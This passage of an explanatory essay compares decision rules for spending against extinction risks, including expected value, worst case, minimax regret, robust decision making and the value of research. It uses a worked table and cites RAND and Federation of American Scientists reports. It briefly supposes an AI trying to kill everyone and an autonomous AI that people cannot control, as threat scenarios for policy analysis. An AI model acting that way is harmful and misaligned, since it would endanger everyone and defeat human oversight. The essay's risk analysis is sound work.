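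Guarding improves as a dominant known route becomes more likely. Let *p* be the probability of that future, with the rest split equally between the other two. Guarding leaves 3*p* + 9.5(1 − *p*), and strengthening shared steps leaves 5*p* + 7(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 2.5 ÷ 4.5, or about 56 per cent, and guarding is better above that. If the rest is split unequally, the threshold stays between 50 and 60 per cent.

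The choice depends only on whether *p* is above or below the threshold of about 56 per cent, so a rough estimate can be enough. Two forecasters who put *p* at 10 and 45 per cent disagree widely, as participants in the existential risk tournament did, but they should both reject guarding. Anyone who refuses to give a probability but chooses to guard is acting as if *p* were above the threshold.

Expected value becomes more controversial when analysts count future people. Willis and colleagues note that there could be perhaps 80 trillion of them, so even a tiny cut in extinction risk might outweigh urgent needs today. They quote the political scientist Joseph Nye, who objects that this would be a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". The dispute matters a great deal for how much to spend on preventing extinction, but it doesn't affect the choice in the table, where every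 plan costs the same and tries to prevent the same loss.

A *worst-case* rule needs no probabilities, because it picks the plan whose worst result is least bad. Here that plan is strengthening shared steps, which never leaves more than 7 per cent. The rule is attractive when the loss is permanent, but it can be far too cautious. Even if everyone were 99 per cent sure that one known route dominated, the rule would still pick shared steps, although that would leave about 5 per cent on average and guarding would leave about 3.

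*Regret* is the difference between a plan's result and the best result any plan could have achieved in the same future. If an unlisted route dominates, guarding leaves 10 per cent and the best plan leaves 7, so guarding has a regret of 3 percentage points. The rule of *smallest maximum regret* selects the plan whose largest regret in any of the futures is lowest. That plan is again strengthening shared steps, with a largest regret of 2 points.

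One weakness of the regret rule is that a lobbyist could change the decision by proposing a plan that nobody wants. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth plan, which takes money from existing defences to guard the easiest route even more heavily. It leaves 1 per cent if a known route dominates and 12 per cent in the other futures. Its largest regret is 6 points, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it sets a new best result for the future where a known route dominates, which raises the largest regret for shared steps to 4 points. The largest regret for guarding stays at 3, so guarding now wins.

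Strengthening shared steps does well under several rules, but this result depends on the numbers in its row. The figure of 7 per cent against an unlisted route is especially hard to justify, because nobody knows which steps such a route would pass through. If the true figure were 10 per cent, all three plans would have the same worst case, and guarding would have the best expected value once *p* passed a third, though strengthening shared steps would still do best on regret.

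A mixture can also beat any single plan. If its results are a weighted average of the plans' results, putting a quarter of the money into guarding and the rest into shared steps leaves 4.5, 7.5 and 7.75 per cent in the three futures, so its largest regret is 1.5 percentage points. Willis and colleagues also recommend a portfolio. They favour measures that work against many hazards, but accept that some dangers, such as an approaching asteroid, need their own defence.

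### Finding where a plan fails

Three futures are too few for most real decisions. *Robust decision making*, which the RAND author Robert Lempert helped develop, tests plans against hundreds or thousands of them. An analyst runs a proposed plan through a computer model many times with different assumptions, then looks for what the runs in which it fails have in common. The people in charge can then change the plan, add a fallback, or decide that the conditions for failure are too unlikely to worry about. After any change, the analyst tests the plan again.

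The table allows a small version of this analysis. Mixing its three futures in steps of 10 per cent, with each future's share ranging from 0 to 100 per cent, gives 66 mixtures, such as 40 per cent known route, 50 per cent spread and 10 per cent unlisted. If a plan fails whenever it leaves more than 7 per cent, guarding fails in 40 mixtures, spreading fails in 45 and strengthening shared steps never fails.

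Guarding always fails when the known route's share is 30 per cent or less and never fails when it is 50 per cent or more. At 40 per cent, it fails only if the unlisted route's share is at least half. This pattern is more useful than the number of failures because the people in charge don't have to agree on every exact probability. They can concentrate on whether the known route's share is likely to be below about 40 per cent and what evidence would show that.

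The result also depends on what counts as failure. If residual risk must be no more than 5 per cent, strengthening shared steps fails in 65 of the 66 mixtures, guarding in 57 and spreading in all of them. A plan that reliably meets a moderate standard may almost never meet a strict one. Failure in 40 of the 66 mixtures does not mean a 61 per cent chance of failure, because nobody has said that the mixtures are equally likely.

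Willis and colleagues recommend this kind of stress test, and plans that can change as new information arrives. For example, a government might begin with the shared steps and agree in advance what evidence would make it move most of the money to one route. This is better than making a single, final choice, but only if somebody watches for the evidence and the government can actually move the money.

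### Robust against everything except the largest risk

A plan can hold up in many futures and still do little about the danger that matters most. For example, the assessment's suggested response and recovery measures include stockpiles and emergency government for a nuclear war, and medicines and good public communication for a pandemic. For AI, the entry is "not applicable", on the grounds that the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

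Suppose the dominant known route is an AI trying to kill everyone, and the shared steps are mostly food and shelter. Strengthening those steps might leave a risk of 9 per cent instead of 5. The largest regret from choosing shared steps then rises to 6 points, and guarding has the best expected value once *p* passes 29 per cent. Shared steps are still the better choice under the worst-case rule because 9 per cent is slightly better than 10, but that would be a poor reason to leave the most likely danger almost untouched.

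Defenders of robust plans can rightly reply that better oversight of powerful AI is a shared step too, like food and shelter. It would reduce the risk from many AI routes to extinction, including ones that nobody has described. But choosing this step assumes that AI deserves most of the attention, which is partly a judgement about probabilities.

### Who chooses the futures?

Under rules that don't use probabilities, whoever lists the futures has a lot of power over which plan wins. We could add a fourth future to the table, in which one known route dominates and is three times as dangerous. In that future, guarding leaves 9 per cent, spreading leaves 21 and strengthening shared steps leaves 15. Guarding now wins on worst case, with 10 per cent against 15 for strengthening shared steps, and on regret, with 3 points against 6, although the plans and the original futures are unchanged. Someone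 who thinks AI is extremely dangerous would insist on including the new future, while a sceptic would call it absurd, so their disagreement about probability becomes a disagreement about which futures to list.

The Federation of American Scientists had to make such a choice. It describes three views of where AI is going. In one, AI is overhyped and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and distraction. In another, it is a powerful but manageable technology. In the third, it may become an autonomous power that people can't control. The report looks for policies that would work across a range of futures, but it examines global risk mainly through the last two views, because the risks are clearest there. That focus is sensible for such a report, but a policy that works in both of those futures could still waste a lot of money if AI turns out to be overhyped.

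Testing thousands of futures makes it harder for analysts to choose only convenient ones, but they still pick the model and the range of each assumption. The best protection is probably to let people who disagree add their own futures. Willis and colleagues similarly favour planning that draws on many communities and their different values.

### When it pays to find out first

Research that identifies the dominant route may be worth more than choosing the better plan. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one known route dominates and a 25 per cent chance of each of the other futures. Strengthening shared steps leaves an average risk of 6 per cent and guarding leaves 6.25 per cent, so choosing the better plan lowers the risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

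Suppose a study could show for certain whether one known route dominates. If one does, the foundation would guard that route, leaving a 3 per cent risk; if not, it would strengthen shared steps, leaving 7 per cent. The average is 5 per cent, one percentage point lower than under any plan the foundation could choose today. If a plan's benefit is proportional to the money spent on it, the study is worth up to a fifth of the budget.

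A less reliable study is worth less, and it is worth nothing for this decision if no possible result would change it. A study that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time would bring the average down to 5.45 per cent. One that is right 55 per cent of the time would change nothing, because even a yes would raise *p* only to 55 per cent, just below the threshold for guarding.

Whether such research is possible depends on the hazard. Astronomers could search for large asteroids that threaten the Earth, but nobody can survey future wars or AI systems. Willis and colleagues expect some of the uncertainty to remain however much governments spend. They call uncertainty that research can reduce "aleatory" and uncertainty that it can't reduce "epistemic", roughly the reverse of how most statisticians use the words. Publishing a study that identified the easiest route would also create an information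 hazard.

Research also takes time. For any AI policy, the Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether the evidence will arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone can speed it up. If the risk is spread evenly over a century and the perfect study takes ten years, a foundation that did nothing until the study was finished would face an average risk of 5.5 per cent. Working on the shared steps in the meantime would lower that to 5.1 per cent, leaving aside the cost of the study.

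Congress also set the interval between assessments at ten years. That is frequent enough for supervolcanoes, but RAND's team finished its literature search in September 2023, before developers had built any of today's leading AI models. The Act doesn't require another assessment until December 2033.
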